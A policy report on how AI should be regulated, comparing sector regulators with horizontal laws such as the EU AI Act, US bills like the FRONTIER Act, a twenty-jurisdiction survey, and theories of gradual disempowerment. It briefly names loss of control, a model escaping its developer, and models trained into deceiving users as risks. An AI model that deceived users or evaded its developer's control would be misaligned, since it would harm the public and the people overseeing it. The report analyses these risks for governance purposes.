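Congress has a similar problem to sector regulators, because each of its committees has its own remit. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which also covered research funding, cybersecurity and jobs. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for developers, became a separate bill under the Energy and Commerce Committee.

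Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, had declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their resistance may be partly about status, but the existing committees also have the staff who know energy, health and banking.

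Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add rules for companies that use AI to help build new AI. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

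In September, three senators, including the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a bill that would give developers a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The bill's text was not public. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, identifies the main dispute as who would run the safety tests.

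### A slow loss of training

Most of these proposals concern sudden disasters. To see how they would handle a gradual one, suppose that law firms begin to use AI to review documents, hospitals to draft notes and banks to screen loans. Trainees used to learn their profession by doing this work, so each employer now hires fewer of them. Ten years later, the country has too few experienced lawyers, doctors and loan officers to check what the models produce. (Whether anything like this has begun is a question for the employment data, which a later section examines.)

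The harm from missed training would be large enough to meet the size threshold in Anthropic's draft. If 100,000 people a year missed their training and each earned $10,000 a year less as a result, they would lose $1 billion in the first year. Over a decade, poorly trained doctors could easily injure more than 50 patients.

The draft would not cover the shortage of experienced lawyers, even if its $1 billion figure were lowered to $1 million. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, but these models are doing what their customers pay for. The risk must also be imminent. For most of the decade the shortage is years away, and once it is close, there is too little time to train lawyers with ten years' experience. A judge would also need to identify a particular model to halt. If several developers share the market, no single model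 causes the loss, and employers could switch to a competitor if one model were halted.

The FRONTIER Act is even harder to trigger in this case. The deaths, injuries or damage must arise from a "single incident", and the financial test counts only damage to or loss of property, so lost wages would not qualify. The same definition of catastrophic risk applies to the publication and reporting duties, so a developer could comply fully without telling anyone that its products were replacing trainees' work across three professions. None of the reported changes in Trahan's version would alter that.

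The NSA would have no reason to object to the models either, since they contain no special knowledge of weapons or hacking. The Ban Superintelligence Act might happen to forbid a model that could replace trainees in many professions, because such a model might match human ability across "a broad range of domains or tasks". But the bill would also forbid using that model in medical research, and it provides no obvious way to detect the loss of training if weaker models caused it.

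Jayapal's charter comes closest, because its duty to prevent public harm does not depend on a single incident and a company would have to defend its record every ten years. The framework would also stop companies from compelling employees to train AI systems meant to replace them, but that would not help the trainees who were never hired. An AI company does not control a law firm's recruitment, and "public harm" is so broad that a court might struggle to say when a developer had broken the duty.

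Other drafts would at least help officials notice the problem. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act had a section on the workforce and supported research into AI's effects on jobs. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors left that subject to other bills when they divided the package. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, whose title begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, includes reports from the Department of Labor and disclosures about AI's effects on jobs.

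Supporters of the narrower bills could fairly reply that the bills are meant to prevent catastrophes, and that a power to shut down a company's main product should have a high threshold. But a law can set a much lower threshold for requiring information than for stopping a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider gathering evidence one of the main purposes of regulating developers, perhaps the main one for now. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can often see roughly how much drafting, reviewing and screening its customers do with them across every field, while the health regulator and the financial supervisor cannot. Combined with employment data, that information could reveal a pattern early. Somebody would still have to decide how to respond, and shutting down the model would rarely be the right answer.

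### Open-weight models

The most common objection is that regulators cannot control a model once its developer publishes its parameters. Anyone can then download this "open-weight" model, change it and run it on their own machines. If open-weight models are only months behind the best ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, halting a dangerous closed model would only delay public access to something similar by those months. Even a one-year gap would not solve the problem.

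The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this. Publishing a model's parameters can count as a substantial modification, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. An emergency order covers altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so someone who has already downloaded the model and works independently can keep using it.

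The best reply is that leading open-weight models are also expensive to train, so few developers make them, and a regulator can act before those developers publish. This argument works for developers within the country's jurisdiction but is much weaker for foreign ones. A bill to bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices, which MeriTalk also describes, would not stop a private firm from using them.

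The objection is more serious for some dangers than for others. One copy of a model may be enough for someone who wants to build a weapon. But a slow loss of training for workers happens only if thousands of law-abiding employers adopt the technology, and sector regulators can find those employers whichever model they use. Developers of open-weight models could still report less, because they cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

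### Uses that nobody foresees

Defenders of sectoral oversight object that a developer cannot know how a bank or clinic will use its model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that legislators cannot know either. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on someone's access to a job, a loan or health care. Read literally, the bill might have required an assessment from a small business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the post.

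They add that some dangers are present in a model before anyone uses it. If training has left a model with a tendency to deceive people, the clinic is unlikely to discover this and may itself be deceived. The developer can at least look for the problem during training.

This is a strong argument for examining developers, but it does not show that they are experts on lending or medicine. A developer can test whether its model tends to leave information out of summaries, but the health regulator is better placed to say which omissions endanger a patient. Ball and Ramakrishnan largely grant this, since they accept that some rules on particular uses may be necessary and exclude single-purpose systems, such as insurance-claims software, from their proposal.

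### Who would control the regulator

A single agency also gives companies one target for their lobbying. The AI Now Institute's study of the FDA shows how an industry can gain influence without breaking any rules. The agency negotiates its fees with drug companies every five years, then reports to them on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA until 2019, joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation. An AI regulator would probably be more exposed to industry influence, because nearly everyone with experience of building frontier models has worked for one of the few companies it would oversee.

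One proposal, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would let the industry write rules under supervision through a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to obey. Its rules would have the force of law, and developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. The plan relies on the organisation's governance and its relationship with the supervising agency to prevent capture. The Trump administration has been considering a body of this kind. Such a body would have plenty of expertise, but the supervisor would also need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule.

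The FRONTIER Act relies instead on private verifiers that compete for business. They must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and they can lose their licences if models they assessed turn out to be unsafe. King expects competition to reward good work, since no developer would want a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Competition could just as easily reward leniency, because each developer chooses its own verifier. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct, so victims could not win damages from a verifier that was only careless.

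## The case for one AI law across all sectors

A horizontal law can cover both the company that builds a shared model and the clinic, bank or school that uses it, whereas a regulator of AI developers would watch only the company. Supporters of a horizontal law argue that if every regulator writes its own AI rules, some rules will contradict each other and some uses will have none. For example, hiring software sold to hospitals and banks might have to pass two incompatible tests for bias, while the same software sold to restaurants might face no test, since few countries have an authority that inspects recruitment. With one law, the legislature sets the basic duties, and each sector's authority applies them in the field it knows.

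Governments can oversee AI across sectors in two ways. A binding horizontal law gives companies duties that authorities can enforce with fines. A "hub and spoke" arrangement adds a central body, the hub, whose technical staff advise the sector regulators, but the regulators keep the power to decide. Google recommended this arrangement to the US Commerce Department in 2023, with the federal standards institute as the hub, and argued against a "Department of AI". Britain's promised central functions and the AI Authority in Holmes's bill are similar.

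A hub mainly remedies a lack of capacity, because one team of engineers can serve twenty regulators that could never each hire their own. It does much less to fill gaps in the law. If no regulator can make a developer hand over its test results, a hub that only advises regulators can't either. A binding law can create that power, and the European Union has gone furthest in trying.

### What the EU AI Act covers

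The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places duties on providers, which put AI products on the market, and on deployers, which use those products in their work. In the running example, the model's developer is a provider and the bank is usually a deployer. The Act has four main parts:

| Part of the Act | Example | Applies from | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Rating people by their social behaviour | February 2025 | National authorities |
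| High-risk uses, listed by field | Judging loan applicants | December 2027, after a delay | National authorities, including financial supervisors |
| AI in products already under EU safety law | Software in a medical device | August 2028, after a delay | Product regulators |
| General-purpose models | The model that the clinic, bank and school share | August 2025 | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |

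The bans apply in every sector. They cover, for example, building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet, and most software that infers the emotions of workers or pupils. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this ban if the product's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The second condition lets an authority act against a general-purpose product even if the provider never said it was for that use.

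The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), groups high-risk uses into eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and justice and elections. A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, train it on suitable data, keep technical records, let people oversee it, and ensure that it is appropriately accurate.

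The law would treat the clinic, the bank and the school quite differently. Screening people for loans is on the high-risk list. The algebra tutor is probably on it if it evaluates pupils' learning, but may not be if it only explains equations. Drafting consultation notes is not on the list, so the clinic's software would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Even a law covering all AI therefore sorts products by field and intended use, much as a sector regulator would.

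The Act also makes suppliers help their customers. If the bank turns a general chatbot into a tool for judging loan applicants, the bank takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then supply documents, warn of known failures and give the bank access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The bank may then have to find the product's faults without help from the company that knows it best.

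The chapter on general-purpose models was a late addition, and it differs from the rest of the Act in regulating a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. Every provider must give technical information to the firms that build on its model and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the figure in most American bills aimed at developers. Unless it successfully argues that its model is an exception, the provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

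### Does slow social harm count as systemic risk?

The legal definition is broad. It includes harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act. If, over ten years, doctors, loan officers and pupils all lost the habit of doing their own work, that could well be a harm to society as a whole.

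However, the definition also requires that the risk be able to spread at scale along the chain from developers to users, as a loss of skill plainly could. The risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is harder to show. If a cheap older model drafts notes well enough that doctors stop writing their own, the developer of an advanced model can argue that the loss of skill is not specific to models like its own.

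In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice, which outside experts had drafted, to help developers meet their duties. The Code begins almost as broadly as the Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by a Dutch group that works on responsible AI, describes an appendix of risk types that includes societal well-being, with examples ranging from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess only four risks:

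- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers that sign the Code must check whether their models would help someone make a nerve agent. They are also expected to look for other systemic risks, but this covers slow social harm only if they identify it themselves. Nobody tells them to check whether a decade of use would leave a country short of doctors who can write notes, and they have a commercial reason not to raise the question. The Code's criteria leave room for gradual risks by giving weight to harms that compound or are hard to reverse, but they also give weight to harms that arrive fast.

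Even a conscientious developer would struggle to measure a gradual harm. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to model providers and not to the AI systems that other firms build on their models. A laboratory test can show what information a model can provide about viruses, but its effect on doctors' skills depends on how thousands of clinics arrange their work. The duty to report serious incidents would not help much, because a slow loss of skill may never produce an incident.

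Developers can also decline to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make such a code generally valid across the Union, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. A developer that does not sign must still obey the Act but can propose its own way of doing so.

Two other parts of the Act come closer to addressing the loss of skills. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the temptation to rely on them too much. This would protect the bank's loan officers but probably not the clinic's doctors. The Act also required providers and deployers in every sector to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI to use it. In 2026 the European Union weakened this duty, partly because it burdened small companies. Companies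 must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Neither version of the duty required anyone to keep the ability to work without AI.

### Late standards and overlapping laws

The high-risk duties are the core of the Act, and by December 2026 they had not begun to apply. Most of them were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June, members of the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Official Journal published the amending law on 24 July and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original date.

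The official reasons were that standards were late and that several countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The Act relies on standards because it is written in general terms. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, for instance, without giving a number for loans or X-rays. Standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, as the legal summary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. Without standards, each company has to guess what its regulator will accept.

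The Commission was also legally required to explain which uses count as high-risk by February 2026, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates even the draft guidelines to 19 May. The effects of postponing the high-risk duties may last well beyond 2027, because a company that sells even one copy of a loan-screening tool before the new deadline can generally keep selling that type without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design.

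The other difficulty has been overlap with sector law. A company that puts AI into a medical device may have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical-device rules, and prepare two sets of documents about much the same risks. The EU has responded by letting the Commission limit particular AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

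Makers of AI-enabled machines will mostly answer to machinery law alone, as makers of aircraft and cars already answer mainly to their own sectors' laws. But the Commission must first write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. If it does, the move to sectoral oversight will change only who enforces the common requirements.

The same amendments centralised more of the oversight of other products. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities keep some cases where a specialised supervisor exists, and they can ask the Office to act on the rest. The Office must decide whether to do so within four months.

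The Commission has been able to enforce the model chapter since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, test a model itself, require changes, restrict sales or order the model off the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or withdrawal order against a model developer appears to have become public by early December. Four months is too short to conclude much from this, since the Commission took two years to issue its first fine under the Digital Services Act.

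The AI Office may not have the expertise to use these powers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report that the Office has hired METR, a group that tests advanced models, to help it assess the risk of losing control of them. They also cite a warning that the Office is under-resourced, which could leave developers to lead in interpreting the Code. The amending law calls for the Office to have enough permanent technical staff but leaves the funding to the EU's budget process.

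### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries and territories outside it, from Japan and Brazil to Kenya. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills.

A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions responded to risks specific to such models. Loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction always counted as such risks. A law written in neutral language qualified only if it targeted a harm such as voice cloning and expressly covered AI-generated material. The researchers then recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, testing models, banning uses or capabilities, or reporting serious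 incidents.

Of the 101 documents in the count, 25 governed a single sector. Those 25 came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions and contained 97 of the 382 provisions, or about a quarter. These figures don't establish how much AI regulation is horizontal and how much is sectoral, because the selection rule excludes most of the laws that defenders of sectoral oversight rely on. For example, it would exclude a general ban on discriminatory lending that never mentions AI.

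The number of provisions is also a poor measure of their strength. The researchers generally made one record per section, so a long-winded document scores higher than a short one with real force. Only 85 of the 382 provisions were binding law. Britain had 12 of these binding provisions, all in two sectoral statutes, although most of its documents were general AI guidance. Guidance can have more force than its legal status suggests. Japan had no binding provisions, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The count also does not show whether an authority has the staff to enforce a rule or whether companies follow it.

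Financial regulators had issued five of the 25 sectoral documents in the study by Schwab and colleagues. None was a statute, but four came from authorities that already supervised the firms they addressed, so a bank that ignores them can expect its supervisor to respond. But the study found that sectoral rules usually kept the older regime's reporting triggers. If a faulty model causes no data breach, service failure or suspicious payment, the bank may have nothing to report. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions dealt with testing the model itself, and none of those four was enforceable.

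Korea shows that a horizontal law can leave a similar gap. Its 2025 AI law places duties on developers and sets a computing threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but has no system for reporting serious incidents. Korea's only provision on reporting is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies, so there would be no equivalent way to report a comparable failure in a school.

The findings are worst for gradual risk. In all twenty jurisdictions, each incident-reporting duty required one company or public body to report on what lay within its own control. Nobody had to combine reports from several developers or compare the same people's experience of several products. Schwab and colleagues conclude that a harm visible only in the aggregate "has no addressee anywhere in the sample". The sample includes the EU, whose law is the most complete of the twenty.

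The study may miss some rules about slow harm, because it counted only risks severe enough to disrupt a sector or cause a serious incident. The researchers found guidance on AI in schools, for example, but none of it met that threshold. Still, such guidance is unlikely to have created a body that combines evidence from schools, clinics and banks. A legislature could create such a body in a horizontal law, but the record of the twenty jurisdictions suggests that writing common rules does not by itself lead anyone to look at combined effects across sectors.

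### China's algorithm registry

China has mixed the two approaches. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, and other ministries wrote separate rules for different kinds of service. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, rules on synthetic images, video and voices in January 2023, and rules on public generative AI services in August 2023. Because the rules are divided by technology rather than by economic sector, a hospital and a shop that offer the same kind of service to the public can fall under the same rules.

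The 2022 rules also created a registry, in which companies must report what an algorithm does, where they use it and their own assessment of its safety. The two later sets of rules use the same registry, so officials did not have to build a new reporting system each time. The registry gives one agency a list of algorithms from many industries, which no sector regulator would have.

China's 2022 rules even cover some slow harms. They forbid recommendation systems that lead users into addiction and require delivery platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when an algorithm assigns the orders. But a company generally has to register only if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which reflects the government's interest in controlling speech. The clinic's note-drafting software and the bank's internal loan model would normally not need to be registered. Companies also register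 algorithms one at a time, so somebody would still have to study the algorithms' combined effects.

### Can one law fit every sector?

Critics object that a law written for every sector will fit none of them. An explanation of how a model reached its answer can help a doctor who has ten minutes to check a diagnosis, but it is useless to a passenger in a self-driving car that must brake in half a second. Defenders of sectoral oversight also point out that acceptable error rates differ between fields, so a single standard would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others. If the legislature instead requires only what is "appropriate", companies won't know how to comply.

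Supporters reply that the legislature can require every provider to measure accuracy, keep records and let a person intervene, but should leave the financial supervisor and the medical regulator to decide how much accuracy is enough. The National Electrical Code works roughly this way, with general wiring rules for all buildings and extra ones for places such as hospitals.

The EU's experience counts partly against this reply. The general duties were ready in 2024, but companies could not apply them confidently without the details, which took longer than planned. Moving machinery back under its own law also suggests that the common procedures suited it poorly. However, sector regulators would have had to settle the same details without the Act. Britain left that work to its sector regulators, and its parliamentary committee still found the law confused.

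The objection is most persuasive in fields such as aviation, where an experienced regulator already approves each product, but the Act largely leaves those fields to their own laws. The objection is much less persuasive in recruitment, which often has no specialised regulator whose rules a common law could displace.

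## The case that gradual risk escapes every regulator with a limited remit

Schwab and colleagues found that none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied required anyone to combine reports of harm from several developers. Some writers on AI risk think the worst slow harms would arise in this gap. They think problems in different parts of society could feed one another, so society as a whole could deteriorate even if every regulator did its own job well. If they are right, the structure of sectoral oversight is inadequate, and neither extra staff nor a slightly wider remit would fix it.

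### How small disruptions could end in collapse

The philosopher Kasirzadeh calls one version of this danger accumulative risk. In this scenario, AI causes many disruptions, none of them close to catastrophic. Each weakens society's resilience a little, until a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that hardly matter individually add up.

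Kasirzadeh's account has four steps, taken from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. First, something small goes wrong, such as an error by one trading program. The error then spreads as other programs respond to it. Its effects compound, because later decisions build on the mistake or because the effects loop back and enlarge the original problem. Eventually the system reaches a threshold at which a minor disturbance can change it abruptly. The blackout of 1965 followed much the same course within seconds, but she describes a process that could take years and run through the economy, politics and the armed forces.

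She illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Convincing fakes have left people unsure what to believe, governments use AI to watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Attackers then use AI to strike power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets. People who no longer trust official information riot, governments with crises at home fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

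The cyberattack is sudden, but nobody can recover from it because of the years of damage that came before. With stable markets and trusted officials, the same blackouts might have meant only a terrible month. An energy regulator could perhaps have prevented the attack by requiring better security, but it could have done nothing about the distrust, which has little to do with energy. A media regulator worried about fakes would not ordinarily ask how they might affect a power cut.

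Kasirzadeh presents this as a thought experiment. She does not say how much disruption would be too much, and she acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of the feedback she describes. She also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local problem can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is an awkward example for her, because most governments and economies survived it, and the connections that spread the virus also helped to distribute the vaccines.

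### What happens when society needs people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without a collapse. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting or choosing what to buy. They think it may matter more that these systems cannot run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

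For more than a century, about 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. Firms therefore need people both to make their products and to buy them. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, competition would push firms to replace their workers, and wages would no longer be the main way money reached households. Businesses might then sell to whoever still had money, which could increasingly be other automated businesses.

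The change could begin before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to take over loan assessment has little reason to learn the skill, and a bank that expects the same has little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It makes the expectation more likely to come true, because the bank will have fewer people who could do the work instead of AI.

Their argument about culture is more speculative. Songs, customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on. Harmful ideas could still spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can produce and circulate ideas among themselves, an ideology no longer needs human followers to survive.

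States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and the army. This has given citizens some bargaining power even under dictators, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they do not need. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might also become less responsive. The precedent is not conclusive, since Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But even the richest oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace many of those too.

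In the extreme outcome, people could no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems had outbid them. In the milder one, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but have less and less say in what happens. The milder outcome may be harder for a sector regulator to notice, because GDP would rise, crime might fall and public services might improve, and almost every authority could report good results.

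The argument depends heavily on AI replacing people in nearly all cognitive work. That had not happened by late 2026, and only 2 per cent of the American firms using AI had told the Census Bureau that they had cut jobs because of it. Kulveit and colleagues describe where the incentives lead if AI keeps improving. Their account is a reason to watch for the process, but it is not evidence that the process has started.

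### Correcting one system with another

An obvious reply is that these systems can correct each other. If automation makes people poor, for example, the government can tax AI companies and pay every household an income.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that government payments to citizens would relieve poverty but warn that they could shift the burden elsewhere. Citizens would come to depend on payments from a government that had once depended on their taxes. They would need the state to look after their interests just as AI was reducing the state's need for them as workers, soldiers and officials. A welfare ministry could still record a complete success, because no welfare ministry measures citizens' loss of political leverage.

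The same difficulty arises with culture. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by deciding what AI systems may publish, but it would then have more power over what its own critics can say. Giving voters more direct control of the government would not solve this, since it would leave policy more exposed to any influence AI had on their opinions.

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that such corrections can backfire and do not show how often they would. State pensions already make millions of people dependent on the government, yet pensioners are not powerless. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that other citizens' taxes pay for those pensions, so the government still needs a working population. That is a fair answer, but it means the danger becomes serious only when most tax revenue no longer comes from people's work.

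### When a limit in each sector is enough

Both accounts depend on harms that make one another worse. A simple formula shows why this matters for regulators. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the harm that AI does inside sector i, as that sector's own regulator would measure it. Let c be the strength with which harms in two different sectors aggravate each other. The total harm, H, is then:

H = Σ x<sub>i</sub> + c × Σ x<sub>i</sub>x<sub>j</sub>

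The first sum runs over the sectors and the second over every pair of sectors.

If c is zero, the total is the sum of the separate harms. A legislature that can tolerate a total of 10 units across ten sectors can cap each sector at 1 unit, and sectoral oversight is then sufficient, even if the regulators never coordinate. The caps are still necessary because a regulator without one might consider 1 unit too small to act on.

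If c is above zero, those caps no longer work. Suppose each of the ten sectors produces exactly 1 unit of harm and c is 0.5. The regulators together see 10 units of harm, and each sector is within its cap. But ten sectors make 45 pairs, and each pair adds 0.5 units, or 22.5 in all. The total harm is 32.5 units, more than three times what the legislature meant to allow.

The gap grows with the number of sectors that the technology reaches:

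| Sectors affected | Harm that regulators see | Pairs of sectors | Total harm if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 32.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 115 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured c for AI, and it would differ between pairs of sectors, since trouble in banking probably harms hospitals more than hairdressers. c could also be negative. If loan officers who lost their jobs retrained as mathematics teachers and eased a shortage in schools, the two sectors' troubles would partly cancel out. With c at −0.1, total harm across the ten sectors would be only 5.5, and their regulators would be overestimating the problem.

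The formula also leaves out time and thresholds, both central to Kasirzadeh's account. But it shows that a critic of sectoral oversight has to prove that AI's harms in different sectors interact, not just that they occur in many sectors or add up to a large total.

The clinic, the bank and the school from earlier in the report could fall on either side of this line. If doctors get out of the habit of writing notes and loan officers stop weighing applications, those may be separate losses that simply add up. But if pupils never learn to set out their own reasoning, the losses in medicine and banking would be harder to reverse, because the clinic and the bank will need to train those pupils if they ever want to rebuild their skills. Neither the health regulator nor the financial supervisor has any power over schools.

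### Five emergency plans and one reserve

In a more concrete case, also invented, a region's ambulance, fire, police, gas and electricity services all use the same AI model to answer emergency calls, and each has laid off most of its call handlers. If the model fails, each service plans to bring in 200 trained people from the same agency, which has only 300. Each service has a different regulator, which sends an inspector to check the plan. All five inspectors approve because the agency has enough people for the one service they are checking, but if the model failed, the five services would need 1,000 people at once.

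Then a faulty update stops the model everywhere. The services ask the agency for 1,000 people, but it can send only 300. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many users at once because they depend on the same component or supplier.

Each inspector assessed their own service correctly. If the ambulance service alone had lost its model, the plan would have worked. Even two simultaneous failures would have needed 400 people. The harm came entirely from the combination of failures, so adding up the five accurate inspection reports would not have revealed it.

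One of the inspectors might have asked the agency about its other clients, and her regulator could then have ordered the ambulance service to hire its own reserve. But it might have been much cheaper for all five services to share the cost of a backup model from a different supplier, and no regulator with power over only one service could have ordered that.

### Why nobody steps in

Several authorities often have some power over a harm that crosses remits, but all of them may fail to act. The law professor Buzbee explained why in 2003 with the idea of a "regulatory commons", in which many authorities could deal with a problem but none has much reason to. The name alludes to a shared pasture, which herders ruin because each gains from adding another animal and none gains much from holding back.

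Buzbee argues that leaving things as they are is especially attractive to regulators when power over a problem is fragmented. An authority that ignores such a problem is unlikely to get the blame, since several others ignored it too. One that acts cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, and it will find it hard to claim credit for any improvement.

If the health regulator ordered doctors to write one in five notes without AI, for example, clinics would immediately complain about the cost. Keeping people able to work without the model might matter only years later, and only if something went wrong. If the model failed, patients would still be affected by the disruption at banks and schools whose regulators had done nothing. It is therefore sensible for each regulator to wait for the others to act.

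This problem is distinct from a lack of staff or legal power, since all three regulators could have plenty of both and still wait. It also helps explain why dispersed harms from electricity went unregulated for so long, although blackouts eventually made the danger too obvious to ignore. A slow loss of skill may never cause an event as obvious as a blackout in New York.

Public bodies do not always avoid new problems. Incoming committee leaders in the US Congress lobbied in 2026 to keep AI within their own jurisdictions. AI was a prominent subject by then, and a committee could take credit for a bill. Buzbee's theory fits best where there is little credit to claim, such as for preventing a harm that might otherwise have appeared in 2040.

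A legislature could overcome the regulatory commons problem by making one authority responsible for the harm. The problem therefore explains why a gap might persist, but it does not show that the gap is structural. The gap would be structural only if no sector regulator could be that authority.

### Would people let it happen?

People other than regulators might also respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that move towards disaster with almost no resistance. He argues that their accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it.

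History supports Jedlička's view that people may resist AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks highly skilled workers may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation were. People could also react to the effects they expect from AI well before those effects occur. He calls a reaction strong enough to redirect the technology a "social singularity", and points out that a forecast of runaway AI could prove false because people believed it and acted.

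He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly. These differences make a single worldwide path to disempowerment less likely.

His criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk has a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and she argues that society's capacity to correct itself declines as damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and argue that companies growing rich from AI would use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades. They also expect countries that hold back to lose out to their rivals. Even in their milder outcome, AI would help governments predict and suppress protest.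 Still, Jedlička is right that neither paper gives organised resistance much of a role.

How much resistance would help depends on whether people can tell what is harming them. The Luddites could see the loom that had replaced them. A graduate whom no law firm ever hires may not know that AI played a part, and a doctor who has forgotten how to write notes may be glad not to have to write them. Resistance also tends to be divided by sector, as regulation is. A writers' union negotiates for writers, so its success doesn't help trainee loan officers.

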